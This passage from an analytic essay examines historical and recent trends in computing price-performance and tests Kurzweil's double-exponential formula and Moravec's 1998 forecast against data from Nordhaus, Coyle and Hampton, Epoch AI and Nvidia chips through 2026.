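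The combined rate depends on how much of the world's computing runs on GPUs. Coyle and Hampton had no data on that, so they tried three assumptions for the years after 2015. If GPUs did 5 percent of computing by the end of the period, price-performance for all chips together doubled every 16 years. With a GPU share of 45 percent, based on the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, it doubled every 5.1 years, and with a share of 50 percent, it doubled every 3.6 years.

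They also tracked what customers in Britain pay to rent computers from Amazon's cloud service, adjusted for hardware speed. Rents fell fastest in late 2013, when competitors entered the market, so they reflect competition as well as engineering. Rents have fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s.

### Chips for AI

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calculates how much computing the average dollar spent on AI chips buys each quarter. The calculation covers 24 chips, weighted by spending. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, the amount grew by about 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. It doubled every 1.7 years, close to the pace Nordhaus found for the postwar decades.

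Three years is a short record, though, and the growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), an earlier estimate for the institute, implies a doubling time of 2.6 years, but it appeared just before most of that jump.

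Part of the advertised progress in AI chips comes from lower numerical precision. A chip can do more calculations per second if each number has fewer bits, and shorter numbers also need less memory and energy. According to the Uptime Institute, a research body for the data-centre industry, a chip's rated speed at 4 bits is 16 times its rated speed at 64 bits. By the same rule, a manufacturer that switches from 32-bit to 4-bit ratings can claim an eightfold gain for an unchanged chip.

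Epoch AI removes this effect by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The 49 percent therefore excludes any speed gained by lowering precision. On this adjusted scale, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 delivers about 200 times the performance of its P100 of 2016 at 5.5 times the price, or roughly 37 times the computing per dollar. If a user ran the older chip on 16-bit numbers and the newer one on 4-bit numbers, and counted only operations, the gain per dollar would be about 150-fold, with lower precision accounting for two of the seven doublings. Those two doublings are useful for many AI models, which tolerate 4-bit numbers, but a simulation of airflow usually needs far more precision.

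The contribution of specialized circuits is harder to isolate. AI chips contain circuits built to multiply matrices, the main arithmetic in machine learning. Coyle and Hampton rated GPUs on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which makes little use of such circuits, and found a doubling time of 3.7 years. On Epoch's scale, the doubling time from the P100 to the GB300 was about 1.7 years. Matrix circuits probably explain a good part of the difference, but the two comparisons also cover different chips and years.

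Chips designed for AI alone look even cheaper. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much computing as one spent on Nvidia's older H100, and a dollar spent on the GB300 bought 2.3 times as much. But Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the GB300 at what Nvidia charges its customers, so part of the TPU's advantage is Nvidia's profit margin. A shift to such chips did not produce the recent growth either. In Epoch's quarterly data, computing per dollar rose 2.8-fold between early 2023 and late 2025 for the Nvidia chips listed by name, compared with 2.5-fold for all chips together.

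These figures all use peak speeds from manufacturers' specification sheets, but real programs often run much slower. Software can also make a task cheaper on the same hardware, according to Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025). Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Hardware that improves by a factor of 1.49 a year can account for only a sixth to a quarter of that decline, measured on a logarithmic scale.

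### Shortages and prices in 2026

Spending on AI chips in Epoch AI's data rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and manufacturers struggled to keep up. In March 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the bottlenecks in 2025 had been high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, rather than the processors themselves.

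Chip output still grew. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power each year, spending must grow by nearly 70 percent a year to make up the rest, which means that larger budgets account for more than half of the growth.

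None of this shows whether buyers were paying more for the same computing in 2026. Epoch AI still gave 49 percent a year in November 2026, but its data series stops at the end of 2025. The series also leaves out rents and gives each chip one fixed price, except the H100, whose price it lowers from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. A shortage that raised the price or rent of an existing chip during 2026 would therefore not have changed the 49 percent figure. The H100 figures also show how little an existing chip's price fell before 2026. Nearly all the improvement came from new generations of chips, so further improvement depends on what manufacturers charge for the next generation.

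A shortage has interrupted a long decline in prices before. The cost of hard-drive storage had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* describes how prices rose and then stayed fairly flat, and how companies that had budgeted for a continued decline got into difficulty. AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* (2015) found that prices were still not substantially lower four years after the floods. Memory-chip capacity had quadrupled every three years for two decades, but manufacturing problems stretched its doubling time to two years after 1998, and it doubled only once between 2006 and 2010.

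### What the differences compound to

Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in growth over a few decades. In 20 years, a quantity that doubles every year grows by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. If it doubles every 1.5 years, the factor is 2^13.3, or about 10,000, and if it doubles every 2.5 years, the factor is 2^8, or 256. At the slowest of these rates, the 20 doublings between Moravec's personal computer of 1997 and the human brain would take 50 years.

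The table applies the same arithmetic to the measured trends. Its fourth column extends each rate over 20 years for comparison only, since many of the rates held for a much shorter time.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time | Growth if sustained for 20 years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computations per kilowatt-hour | 1946–2009 | 1.57 years | 6,800-fold | Koomey and colleagues |
| Computations per unit of energy | After 2000 | 2.6 years | 210-fold | Koomey and Naffziger |
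| Storing, moving and transforming information | Nineteenth century to early 2000s | About 2 to 4 years | 30- to 540-fold | Koh and Magee |
| Instructions per second per dollar | From the 1940s | 1.5 to 1.7 years | 3,700- to 10,000-fold | AI Impacts |
| Ordinary processors, per dollar | 2000–2005 | 1.5 years | 7,900-fold | Coyle and Hampton |
| Ordinary processors, per dollar | 2005–2015 | 3.4 years | 63-fold | Coyle and Hampton |
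| Ordinary processors, per dollar | 2015–2022 | 21 years (7.7 without one score) | 2-fold (6-fold) | Coyle and Hampton |
| GPUs, 32-bit, per dollar | 2006–2015 | 2.1 years | 710-fold | Coyle and Hampton |
| GPUs, 32-bit, per dollar | 2015–2022 | 3.7 years | 43-fold | Coyle and Hampton |
| AI chips, adjusted for precision, per dollar | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 2,900-fold | Epoch AI |

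## How Kurzweil chose his machines and fitted his curve

On Kurzweil's chart of computing, the doubling time shrinks steadily, from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966 and one year by 2001. He took this as evidence of double exponential growth and later wrote equations to explain it. The curve's smooth bend depends heavily on a few machines from before the Second World War, and nobody built the earliest of them.

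### Forty-nine famous machines

Kurzweil plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, for what he called 49 famous calculators and computers. They include a relay machine that British codebreakers used in World War II, the vacuum-tube computer that CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, and the personal computer to which he dictated his essay. By his estimate, the industry took ninety years to reach a million instructions per second for $1,000, and by 2001 it was adding another million every day.

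A doubling time of three years gives about 13 doublings between 1910 and 1950, or a ten-thousandfold gain. The one-year doubling time applies only to the end of the period. Yearly doubling from 1966 on would give more than 40 doublings between the Second World War and 2001, but Kurzweil counts slightly more than 32 in his chessboard comparison. The formula he later fitted to the data implies an average doubling time of about a year and a half between 1966 and 2001.

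Kurzweil traces the trend back to the mechanical devices of the 1890 US census. The word "calculation" fits these early machines only loosely, yet his scale treats one count by a census machine as the same kind of operation as one Pentium instruction. According to Nordhaus, Herman Hollerith's census tabulator could not subtract, multiply or divide. It only counted the people in each category, but did so much faster than any other method. In a government test in 1889, it processed 10,491 punched cards in five and a half hours, or about one every two seconds.

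*Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, Kurzweil's source notes for the 2005 version of the chart, lists several chronologies of computing from the web, a magazine article and an Army history of its own computers. When Kurzweil (2007) showed an audience Moravec's chart after his own, he said it contained "different computers" but "the same progression". Some agreement between the two charts was inevitable, since he had drawn on Moravec's list.

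### Babbage's engines

Kurzweil's chart starts with Babbage's Analytical Engine, which he dates to about 1900 because he thought someone could have built it by then. Babbage had the idea more than sixty years earlier. In 1833 he had a working model of part of his Difference Engine, a machine for calculating mathematical tables. A year later, as Scientific American's *The Origin of Computing* recounts, he gave it up for a far more ambitious design that could carry out any mathematical calculation. Punched cards would control the Analytical Engine, and its next step could depend on an earlier result. It was still only partly built when he died in 1871, according to Trinity College Dublin.

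In 1878, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science considered whether to complete Babbage's Analytical Engine. *Analytic Engine* reports that the committee admired the design but advised against building it. The members could not estimate the cost and were not sure that the machine would work. Mark Brader's *A Chronology of Digital Computing Machines (to 1952)*, one of the chronologies in Kurzweil's source notes, says under 1879 that the committee found the engine impossible to complete now that Babbage was dead.

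Babbage's son Henry kept working on a small part of the Analytical Engine. By 1910 he had built a mill, the unit that does the arithmetic, and a printing apparatus. The machine produced a list of multiples of pi, with errors, but it had no memory and wasn't programmable. Atlas Obscura lists it among the exhibits at the Science Museum in London. This fragment is the closest anyone came to the full engine around 1900, so Kurzweil's date seems optimistic.

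The Science Museum built Difference Engine No. 2, Babbage's simplified second version of the machine. It finished the main part in June 1991, two hundred years after his birth, and added the printing mechanism in 2002. According to the Science Museum Group, the machine is made of iron, steel and bronze and is 3.4 metres long. Doron Swade, the curator who oversaw the work, told SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing, that it has 8,000 parts, weighs five tonnes and "works as Babbage intended".

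The Science Museum built the Difference Engine, and it works. Nordhaus, citing Swade's book, instead writes that the British Museum tried to build it in the 1990s and that the result failed to perform its tasks. These errors do not affect his data, because he never rated a Babbage machine.

The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* concludes that Babbage could have had parts made precisely enough, and that his project failed at least as much because of politics, money and personalities. This is the best argument for Kurzweil's point, because it means Victorian engineers could probably have built a complicated calculating machine that worked. But the Difference Engine only makes tables, and the Analytical Engine was a much larger undertaking. Calculating price-performance also requires a speed and a price. The committee of 1878 could not estimate a price even with Babbage's drawings,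 so any figure for 1900 would rest on guesses for both.

### Tuomi's objections and Kurzweil's reply

Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish computer scientist who had already written a critical paper on Moore's law, examined Kurzweil's data in *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change* (2003). He objected to Kurzweil's date for the Analytical Engine, his price for the IBM 7090, a transistor mainframe of 1959, and his use of theoretical speeds instead of the speeds machines reached in actual work. Kurzweil replied the same year that removing such points hardly changes the trend. He added that only the most cost-effective machine of each date should count, because the others don't show what the technology of the day could do.

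Kurzweil is right about the Analytical Engine, at least with respect to his doubling times. His three-year doubling time covers 1910 to 1950, so the engine's point at 1900 lies outside it. Moving the engine to the 1830s would not help a critic of double exponential growth either, because it would spread the same early progress over a much longer time, making the early line flatter and the later bend sharper.

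An error in the price of a single mainframe matters even less. If Kurzweil had the 7090's price wrong by a factor of two, the machine's point on the chart would be off by one doubling, or about two years of progress at the time, whereas his fitted curve rises by nearly fifty doublings over the century.

Theoretical speed is a more serious problem because it can affect every point. If all machines ran at half their rated speed, the whole line would move down but keep its slope. The slope changes only if the ratio of rated to working speed changes over time. If that ratio had grown tenfold between 1950 and 2001, Kurzweil's curve would lose a little over 3 of its roughly 32 doublings for those years, and the average doubling time would rise from 1.6 to 1.8 years. That difference would matter for a forecast, but it is too small to eliminate the exponential growth.

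So none of Tuomi's three objections overturns the trend. The rule in Kurzweil's reply causes him more trouble.

### The best machine of each date

Plotting only the best machines makes sense when the question is how much computing $1,000 could buy, because overpriced computers from the same year don't change the answer. Nagy and colleagues also use only record-setting machines. They note that this is practical because historical data have many gaps, and a researcher who needs only the records does not have to track every product.

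But a record can never fall, so the rule hides any period in which most computers stop improving. Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, has updated Kurzweil's chart for years, and in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) he describes each dot as the frontier of its day. His *The Moore's Law Update* (2024) shows a gain of 10²¹ in 128 years, an average doubling time of 1.8 years. He notes that thousands of invisible dots lie below the line, including everything that Intel made in the previous fifteen years. The recent dots are GPUs and then chips for neural networks, some of them rated on 8-bit numbers. Progress in ordinary processors slowed sharply in those years, as Coyle and Hampton found, but Jurvetson's chart doesn't show this. Like the first machine on Kurzweil's chart, the last one on Jurvetson's had not been built. Its dot is a prediction for 2026, based on what would happen if the chipmaker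 Mythic moved an existing design to a newer manufacturing process.

The rule also requires that the chosen machines were the best, and fame is a poor guide to that. One useful test is the 1905 Burroughs adding machine in Nordhaus's data. It cost $359, or about $7,000 in 2000 dollars, since American consumer prices rose roughly twentyfold in between. It worked at six or seven times the speed of a clerk, or about one addition per second, so $1,000 in 2000 dollars bought one addition every seven seconds. The formula Kurzweil fitted to his own data gives one calculation every twelve hours for the same sum in 1905.

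If an addition counts as a calculation, the Burroughs was nearly 6,000 times better than the curve. The advantage may be smaller, because Burroughs probably exaggerated the machine's speed. If it was less than three times as fast as a clerk, as the electric calculator in the Tokyo abacus contest was, it was still about 2,400 times better than the curve. Counting the operator's wages would reduce the gap to a factor of between 400 and 1,000. Kurzweil's curve does not reach the level of this 1905 machine until about 1940.

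A consistent best-machine rule would therefore exclude the slow, expensive machines that give the early part of the chart its slope. The curve's value in 1950 is only three or four doublings above the Burroughs of 1905, so each doubling took more than ten years on average. The growth rate still rises over the century, and by more than Kurzweil says. But it no longer looks like one smoothly accelerating process, because the line stays nearly flat for decades and then turns steeply upward when electronic computers arrive. This resembles the break that Nordhaus dated to 1944.

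Even without this problem, the early slope would be uncertain, because reliable data from before 1940 are scarce. If the chart's value for 1910 were wrong by a factor of ten, the doubling time for 1910 to 1950 could be anything from 2.4 to 4 years.

Without the prewar machines, Kurzweil's own figures still show some acceleration, from two years per doubling to one, but other data show it less clearly. Nordhaus's postwar rates fell for forty years before they rose again, and they end only modestly above where they started. Sandberg and Bostrom fitted a single exponential to the period, according to AI Impacts. Kurzweil was right that he could drop any one of the early points Tuomi questioned, but without any of the early machines he has little evidence for a smooth double exponential.

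### Deriving the double exponential

Kurzweil also had a theoretical reason to expect one. He sets it out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. The model uses V for the speed of computation per unit cost, W for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t for time. Computers improve in proportion to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to the power of the computers that people use to produce it:

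V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. The doubling time is 0.69/(c₁c₂), which never changes. Feedback between computers and knowledge therefore produces only a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

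To bend the line upward, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that people devote to computation, and assumes that they grow exponentially too:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

Substituting again gives dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W. If both sides are divided by W, the left side is the percentage growth rate of knowledge and the right side is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t). The growth rate itself now grows exponentially, at the rate c₄. Adding up this growth over time gives

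W = A exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

where A is a constant that depends on the starting point. This is a double exponential, and since V is proportional to W, computing power follows the same path.

All of the acceleration comes from N. Kurzweil assumes that N grows exponentially rather than deriving it, though he cites the growth of the economy and of the computer industry as reasons.

In Kurzweil's model, the growth rate of computing is proportional to N, the resources devoted to it. If the doubling time fell from two years in the 1950s to one year around 2001, N should have doubled over that period. Kurzweil put N at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, so his equations imply about half a trillion a year in the 1950s, far more than was spent on computers then. Nordhaus's figures also suggest that N much more than doubled. The share of computing equipment in the American capital stock rose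 23-fold between 1945 and 2000, and the capital stock grew as well. If N had risen 23-fold, the model would have cut a doubling time of two years to about a month.

The obvious fix is to assume that extra money has diminishing returns, so ten times the spending produces much less than ten times the progress. This seems likely, but it is a different model, and anyone proposing it would have to say how fast the returns diminish.

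The other important assumption is strict proportionality, and the result is extremely sensitive to it. Kurzweil calls V = c₁W conservative because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. For example, a better circuit and a better algorithm each speed up the same computer by some factor. Suppose that knowledge grows in proportion to N × V^a, where a = 1 is Kurzweil's case and a below 1 means that each further improvement in computers helps research a little less than the last. If N still grows at the rate c₄, the equations give the following paths.

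| Value of a | Growth of computing power in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Exponential, at the rate 2c₄ |
| 0.9 | Exponential, at the rate 10c₄ |
| 1 | Double exponential |
| Any value above 1 | Infinite at a definite date |

The model produces a double exponential only when a is exactly 1. When a is 0.9 and resources grow by 5 percent a year, computing power doubles every 1.4 years forever, with no acceleration. That is close to the average postwar pace. When a is slightly above 1, the model has a finite-time singularity.

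Kurzweil's appendix lists several equations that reach infinity, including dW/dt = W². He rejects them because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because he finds that the data so far match a double exponential. The physical argument is sound, but it shows only that such an equation must fail at some point. A double exponential that ran for long enough would fail too, since finite matter and energy also rule out large enough finite amounts of knowledge.

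Kurzweil's verbal account of the law of accelerating returns fits the equations he rejects better than the one he keeps. He writes that people devote more resources to improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective. If so, N should depend on V. But if N rises with any positive power of V, the total exponent is greater than 1 and the formula becomes infinite at a definite date. He avoids this in the appendix by making N depend only on time.

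He offers a second derivation, which starts from networks. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, proposed that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of users, n². Kurzweil thinks this is too high. If the internet doubles in size, he argues, it becomes more useful to him but not twice as useful, so he estimates that the value for each user grows with log n and the total with n log n. Applied to knowledge, this gives

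dW/dt = W + W ln W

The solution is again a double exponential, but here the acceleration comes from within the system and doesn't require growing resources. This result depends on the network rule. With Metcalfe's n², the same reasoning gives dW/dt = W² and a finite-time singularity. If each user gains a fixed amount regardless of the network's size, growth is only exponential. Kurzweil's reason for choosing log n is plausible for the internet, but his only evidence that facts about computer design combine in the same way is the match with his chart.

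### Do the data favour faster-than-exponential growth?

The strongest independent support for Kurzweil comes from Nagy and colleagues, who rejected a constant doubling time in all six series they studied and found that doubling times were shrinking. Their statistics were more careful than those of earlier fits. Koh and Magee, who collected the data, had drawn straight lines through them and treated each record as separate evidence. Nagy and colleagues accounted for the tendency of one unusually good machine to be followed by others like it, which means that two records a year apart carry less information than two from different decades.

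They are much less certain about the shape. The double exponential fit slightly worse than the two alternatives, but they say it might still predict best. They distrust the best-fitting curve, a pair of joined exponentials, because no theory explains why there should be two growth rates, and if there can be two, a third could appear next year. For the same reason, they do not regard the breaks in their fits as technological revolutions, although Nordhaus regards his that way. Jurvetson had warned them that people can tell almost any story by choosing where to split a trend, so they let the computer choose the break.

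This caution makes sense for a statistician who has only the data points. But for computing, there is evidence outside the chart for a break in the 1940s, when electronic computers arrived and removed the human operator who had limited the speed of every earlier calculator.

Nagy and colleagues also proposed a mechanism for their own curve. A record-breaking machine needs many separate advances, and engineers can build it only when the last of them is ready. If the advances are numerous and independent, the date of the last one follows one of three standard probability distributions. Let F(t) be the probability that all the advances are ready by time t. They set the cost of the technology equal to −log F(t), because only the logarithm makes the costs of independent technologies additive. Performance, the inverse of cost, then follows exactly the formula they fitted to the data.

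Under this theory, growth is faster than exponential if there is a date by which all the advances are certain to be ready. At that date F(t) reaches 1, the cost falls to zero and performance becomes infinite. The other two distributions have no such date and give exponential or slower growth. The theory allows acceleration but does not predict it, and we can tell which case applies only from the data. It also treats the cost of a technology as a measure of how surprising its arrival is, a neat idea with little direct evidence.

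Only the four series on storage and cables are independent of Moravec's list of machines. Their doubling times also shrank, which supports the general claim that information technology sped up over the long run. But they cannot show that computing sped up smoothly before 1940, or that it followed a double exponential.

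## How the extrapolations have turned out

Many different curves fit the computing record up to 2001, so the years since then are a better test. Kurzweil made such a test possible by printing an exact formula. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he wrote that the computing data of the twentieth century match

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. For 1900 the inner power equals 1, so S is 10^(6 − 11), or one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000 it equals 3.4, and S is 10^(20.4 − 11), or 2.5 billion calculations per second.

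| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 10^9.4 (2.5 billion) | 14.5 months |
| 2010 | 10^12.1 (1.1 trillion) | 12.8 months |
| 2023 | 10^16.0 (11 quadrillion) | 10.9 months |
| 2026 | 10^17.0 (110 quadrillion) | 10.5 months |

Kurzweil put the capacity of a human brain at 10^16 calculations per second. He used the formula to predict that $1,000 would buy that capacity around 2023 and one cent would buy it around 2037. Around 2049, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, the capacity of ten billion brains. The later values are forecasts, but the value for 2000 is not, because the book came out in 2005 and the fit covers the twentieth century.

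### Machines on sale against the formula

The next table compares the formula with machines that people could buy. The first is the Dell from Nordhaus's draft, a complete computer rated in instructions per second. The others are Nvidia's top gaming cards of their day, which have a published price and are a cheap source of arithmetic. Their speeds are Nvidia's own peak ratings. Kurzweil's appendix does not name a base year, so I converted all launch prices to 2005 dollars. The last column gives the number of years between the machine and the year in which the formula reaches the machine's value.

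| Year | Formula | Machine | Precision | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Result | In years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 8.0 × 10⁹ | Dell computer | Instructions | 2.3 × 10⁹ | 3.5-fold shortfall | 2 behind |
| 2010 | 1.1 × 10¹² | GeForce GTX 480 | 32-bit | 3.0 × 10¹² | 2.6-fold excess | 1.5 ahead |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | GeForce RTX 4090 | 32-bit | 7.9 × 10¹³ | 140-fold shortfall | 7 behind |
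| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | GeForce RTX 4090 | 4-bit | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 9-fold shortfall | 3 behind |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | GeForce RTX 5090 | 32-bit | 8.5 × 10¹³ | 1,300-fold shortfall | 10 behind |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | GeForce RTX 5090 | 4-bit | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 80-fold shortfall | 6 behind |

The starting level is uncertain. The series that AI Impacts describes puts ordinary processors at only about 0.2 MIPS per dollar in 2000, a 13-fold shortfall. The Dell offered about twelve times as much per dollar in 2002. Two years of progress can't explain that difference, so the two sources must be measuring different things.

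The GTX 480 cost $499 in 2010 and did up to 1.34 trillion operations per second. It ran no faster on shorter numbers, so it has only one row. Working backward from the RTX 4090 at the rates Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs gives a similar figure for 2010.

The post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* lists the RTX 4090 at 82.58 trillion operations per second and $1,600. The post labels this an 8-bit speed, but it is Nvidia's 32-bit rating. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. The table above excludes these doubled speeds, but the post's figures for the H100, a data-centre chip, appear to include them.

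Data-centre chips do not close the gap either. Google's TPU v6e, the best value for money in Epoch AI's data, delivered 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar in 2025. Dividing by eight and adjusting for inflation gives 7.5 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second for $1,000 in 2005 dollars. The formula's value for 2026 is 150 times higher, even when the chip is priced at what it costs Google.

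Both simplifications in this comparison favour the later machines. The Dell's price includes a processor, memory, storage, a power supply and a case, which a $1,999 RTX 5090 needs but doesn't come with. Someone who spends $1,000 on those parts gets a third less computing per dollar than the table shows.

Peak speed is also higher than working speed. Nvidia's rating assumes that every arithmetic unit on the chip finishes an operation in every cycle, but the units often wait for data from memory. In an older collection of prices by AI Impacts, a billion operations per second cost 3 to 30 cents on a GPU at its theoretical peak, compared with 71 cents on ordinary processors and $2.94 on supercomputers at measured speeds. These are different machines, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using peak speeds, but the gap is large enough to matter.

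With these corrections, the excess in 2010 disappears. A GTX 480 in a $1,000 computer, working at half its peak speed, would fall about a third short of the formula's prediction. That is a good result for a forecast of exponential growth, so Kurzweil's curve was roughly right five years after he published it, but it failed after that.

A constant doubling time would have been much more accurate. Starting from the formula's value for 2000 and doubling every 18 months gives 1.0 × 10¹⁴ for 2023, only 30 percent above the RTX 4090's 32-bit figure. The error up to 2023 therefore came from assuming that growth would keep accelerating. By 2026 even the constant-rate projection is five times too high, because the RTX 5090 offered only 8 percent more 32-bit arithmetic per constant dollar than the RTX 4090 had more than two years earlier.

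The growth in between was also very uneven. Price-performance rose 1,300-fold from the Dell to the GTX 480, equivalent to doubling every nine months, but much of that came from replacing a general-purpose computer with a bare graphics card. From the GTX 480 to the RTX 4090, 32-bit price-performance doubled every 2.7 years. A forecaster can count the switch to GPUs as progress, as Kurzweil would, but a switch like this raises price-performance once without permanently changing its growth rate.

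### The chart Kurzweil drew in 2024

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil replaced the chart with one that starts in 1939, with the first programmable computers, which he says makes the machines more comparable. He says estimates for earlier devices extend the trend back to at least the 1880s, but the new chart omits the adding machines and Babbage's engine. It shows the best price-performance achieved, in calculations per second per constant 2023 dollar, and Kurzweil describes the result as "a roughly straight line". The new chart therefore shows ordinary exponential growth, not the double exponential of 2001.

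He gave the end points to the radio programme Science Friday: 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 and 135 billion on the latest machine. That is a 19-quadrillion-fold increase, or 54 doublings in 84 years, with an average doubling time of 18.6 months. In a review of the book for the Spectator, Honigmann gives the figure for 2005 as about 12 million, which makes it possible to split the period:

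| Period | Growth | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1939–2005 | 1.7 trillion-fold | 19.5 months |
| 2005–2023 | 11,200-fold | 16 months |

Kurzweil himself uses both figures in the second row. The doubling time did shrink by about a fifth, but in 2005 he had written that computing power was already doubling every year. The rate he now claims is slower than that, and much slower than the eleven-month doubling time his formula gives for 2023. He also writes that price-performance rose 2.8-billion-fold between 1969 and 2016, which is one doubling every 18 months and again suggests a fairly steady trend.

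In his own data, $1,000 bought 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2023, or 2.1 × 10¹⁴ in 2005 dollars. His formula had forecast 10¹⁶, about fifty times the 2005-dollar figure. The essay *Halfway to the Singularity* makes a similar comparison and puts the shortfall at two orders of magnitude. The formula was already too high for 2005, the year he published it, giving 2.6 times the value in his later data.

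The 2023 machine appears to be Google's TPU v5e, an AI chip that does 393 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Google rents out this chip but does not sell it, so Kurzweil would have needed to convert an hourly rent into a purchase price. AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* does this conversion for an older model. Google charged $6.50 an hour for a unit that did 180 trillion operations per second. Renting it continuously for three years cost $171,000, which gives 1.05 billion operations per second per dollar.

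The result depends on the assumption of three years' rent. Counting only one year's rent as the price would triple the same machine's computation per dollar. A figure of 135 billion per dollar puts the price of a TPU v5e at about $2,900, while the post on super-exponential growth estimated $4,730, partly from the same kind of hourly rates. Rent also covers electricity, buildings and the owner's profit, which a purchase price leaves out. In 2015, according to AI Impacts, cloud computing cost around a hundred times as much as other forms of computing. Using rental prices therefore makes the last points on the chart hard to compare with the earlier machines, though it doesn't necessarily make progress look faster.

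Kurzweil has since raised the end point to half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*. The new figure is probably for a newer chip, and it would still be about one-thirtieth of his formula's value for 2024.

He nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". Extending his 2023 figure at his current doubling time of 16 months moves his three dates as follows.

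| What the money buys | Date in 2005 | Date at 16 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One brain (10¹⁶) for $1,000 | 2023 | 2030 |
| One brain for one cent | 2037 | 2053 |
| Ten billion brains (10²⁶) for $1,000 | 2049 | 2075 |

The first date moves only seven years later, but the last moves 26 years later, because the doubling time in the formula keeps shrinking, which brings distant dates forward more than near ones.

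Kurzweil can reply that the 2045 date does not depend on the formula. The main text of his 2005 book has a slower forecast than its appendix. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs his argument for 2045, he starts from 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000 in the early 2030s. The appendix's formula reaches that level around the start of 2026. If his 2023 figure doubles every 16 months, it will reach that level in about 2035, only slightly late. So the evidence since 2005 refutes the double exponential but fits fairly well with the slower forecast that he used for his best-known date.

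### Moravec's forecast of 1998

Moravec made a less precise prediction with a later deadline. He expected 100 million MIPS, his estimate for the human brain, to reach home computers before 2030. He chose $1,000 as the target price because a machine that imitates a person makes economic sense only if it costs less than a person.

The target is 10¹⁴ instructions per second (100 million MIPS) per $1,000, in 1998 dollars, by 2030. If one 32-bit operation on a graphics card counts as one instruction, the RTX 4090 fell 6 percent short at 94 million MIPS per $1,000, and the RTX 5090 reached 102 million in 2025, about five years early. A complete computer with an RTX 5090 and $1,000 of other parts provides about 68 million MIPS per $1,000, so it needs only about 50 percent more performance per dollar by 2030.

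Ordinary processors are still far short of Moravec's target. The processor series described by AI Impacts reaches about 630,000 MIPS for $1,000 in 2014, about 1/160 of the target, and progress slowed after that. Whether Moravec was right therefore depends on whether a graphics card counts.

His own paper has evidence both against and for judging the forecast by a GPU's peak speed. He rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 3 million MIPS when it played chess but at only a thousand MIPS for general purposes, because its chess chips could do nothing else. A GPU is far more flexible than those chips, though it reaches its peak only on tasks that divide into many identical parts. On the other hand, he derived the brain's 100 million MIPS from the retina. He estimated that a robot needs 1,000 MIPS to detect edges and motion as well as a human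 retina does, then multiplied by 100,000 because the brain is that much larger. Detecting edges in a million-point image is an ideal task for a GPU. I would count the forecast as essentially correct for peak arithmetic, but not yet for a general-purpose home computer.

Moravec was right about the largest machines. In 1998 the top supercomputers did a few million MIPS, and he wrote that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough to match the brain. IBM's Roadrunner passed a billion MIPS in 2008, ten times what he estimated was needed, though on floating-point arithmetic.

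Moravec allowed a larger margin for error than Kurzweil did. He thought that computers were doubling in power every year, a rate that would have met his target by about 2017, and hinted that the pace might increase. Because he allowed until 2030, he could still be right if the doubling time were about 20 months.

### How fast forecast errors grow

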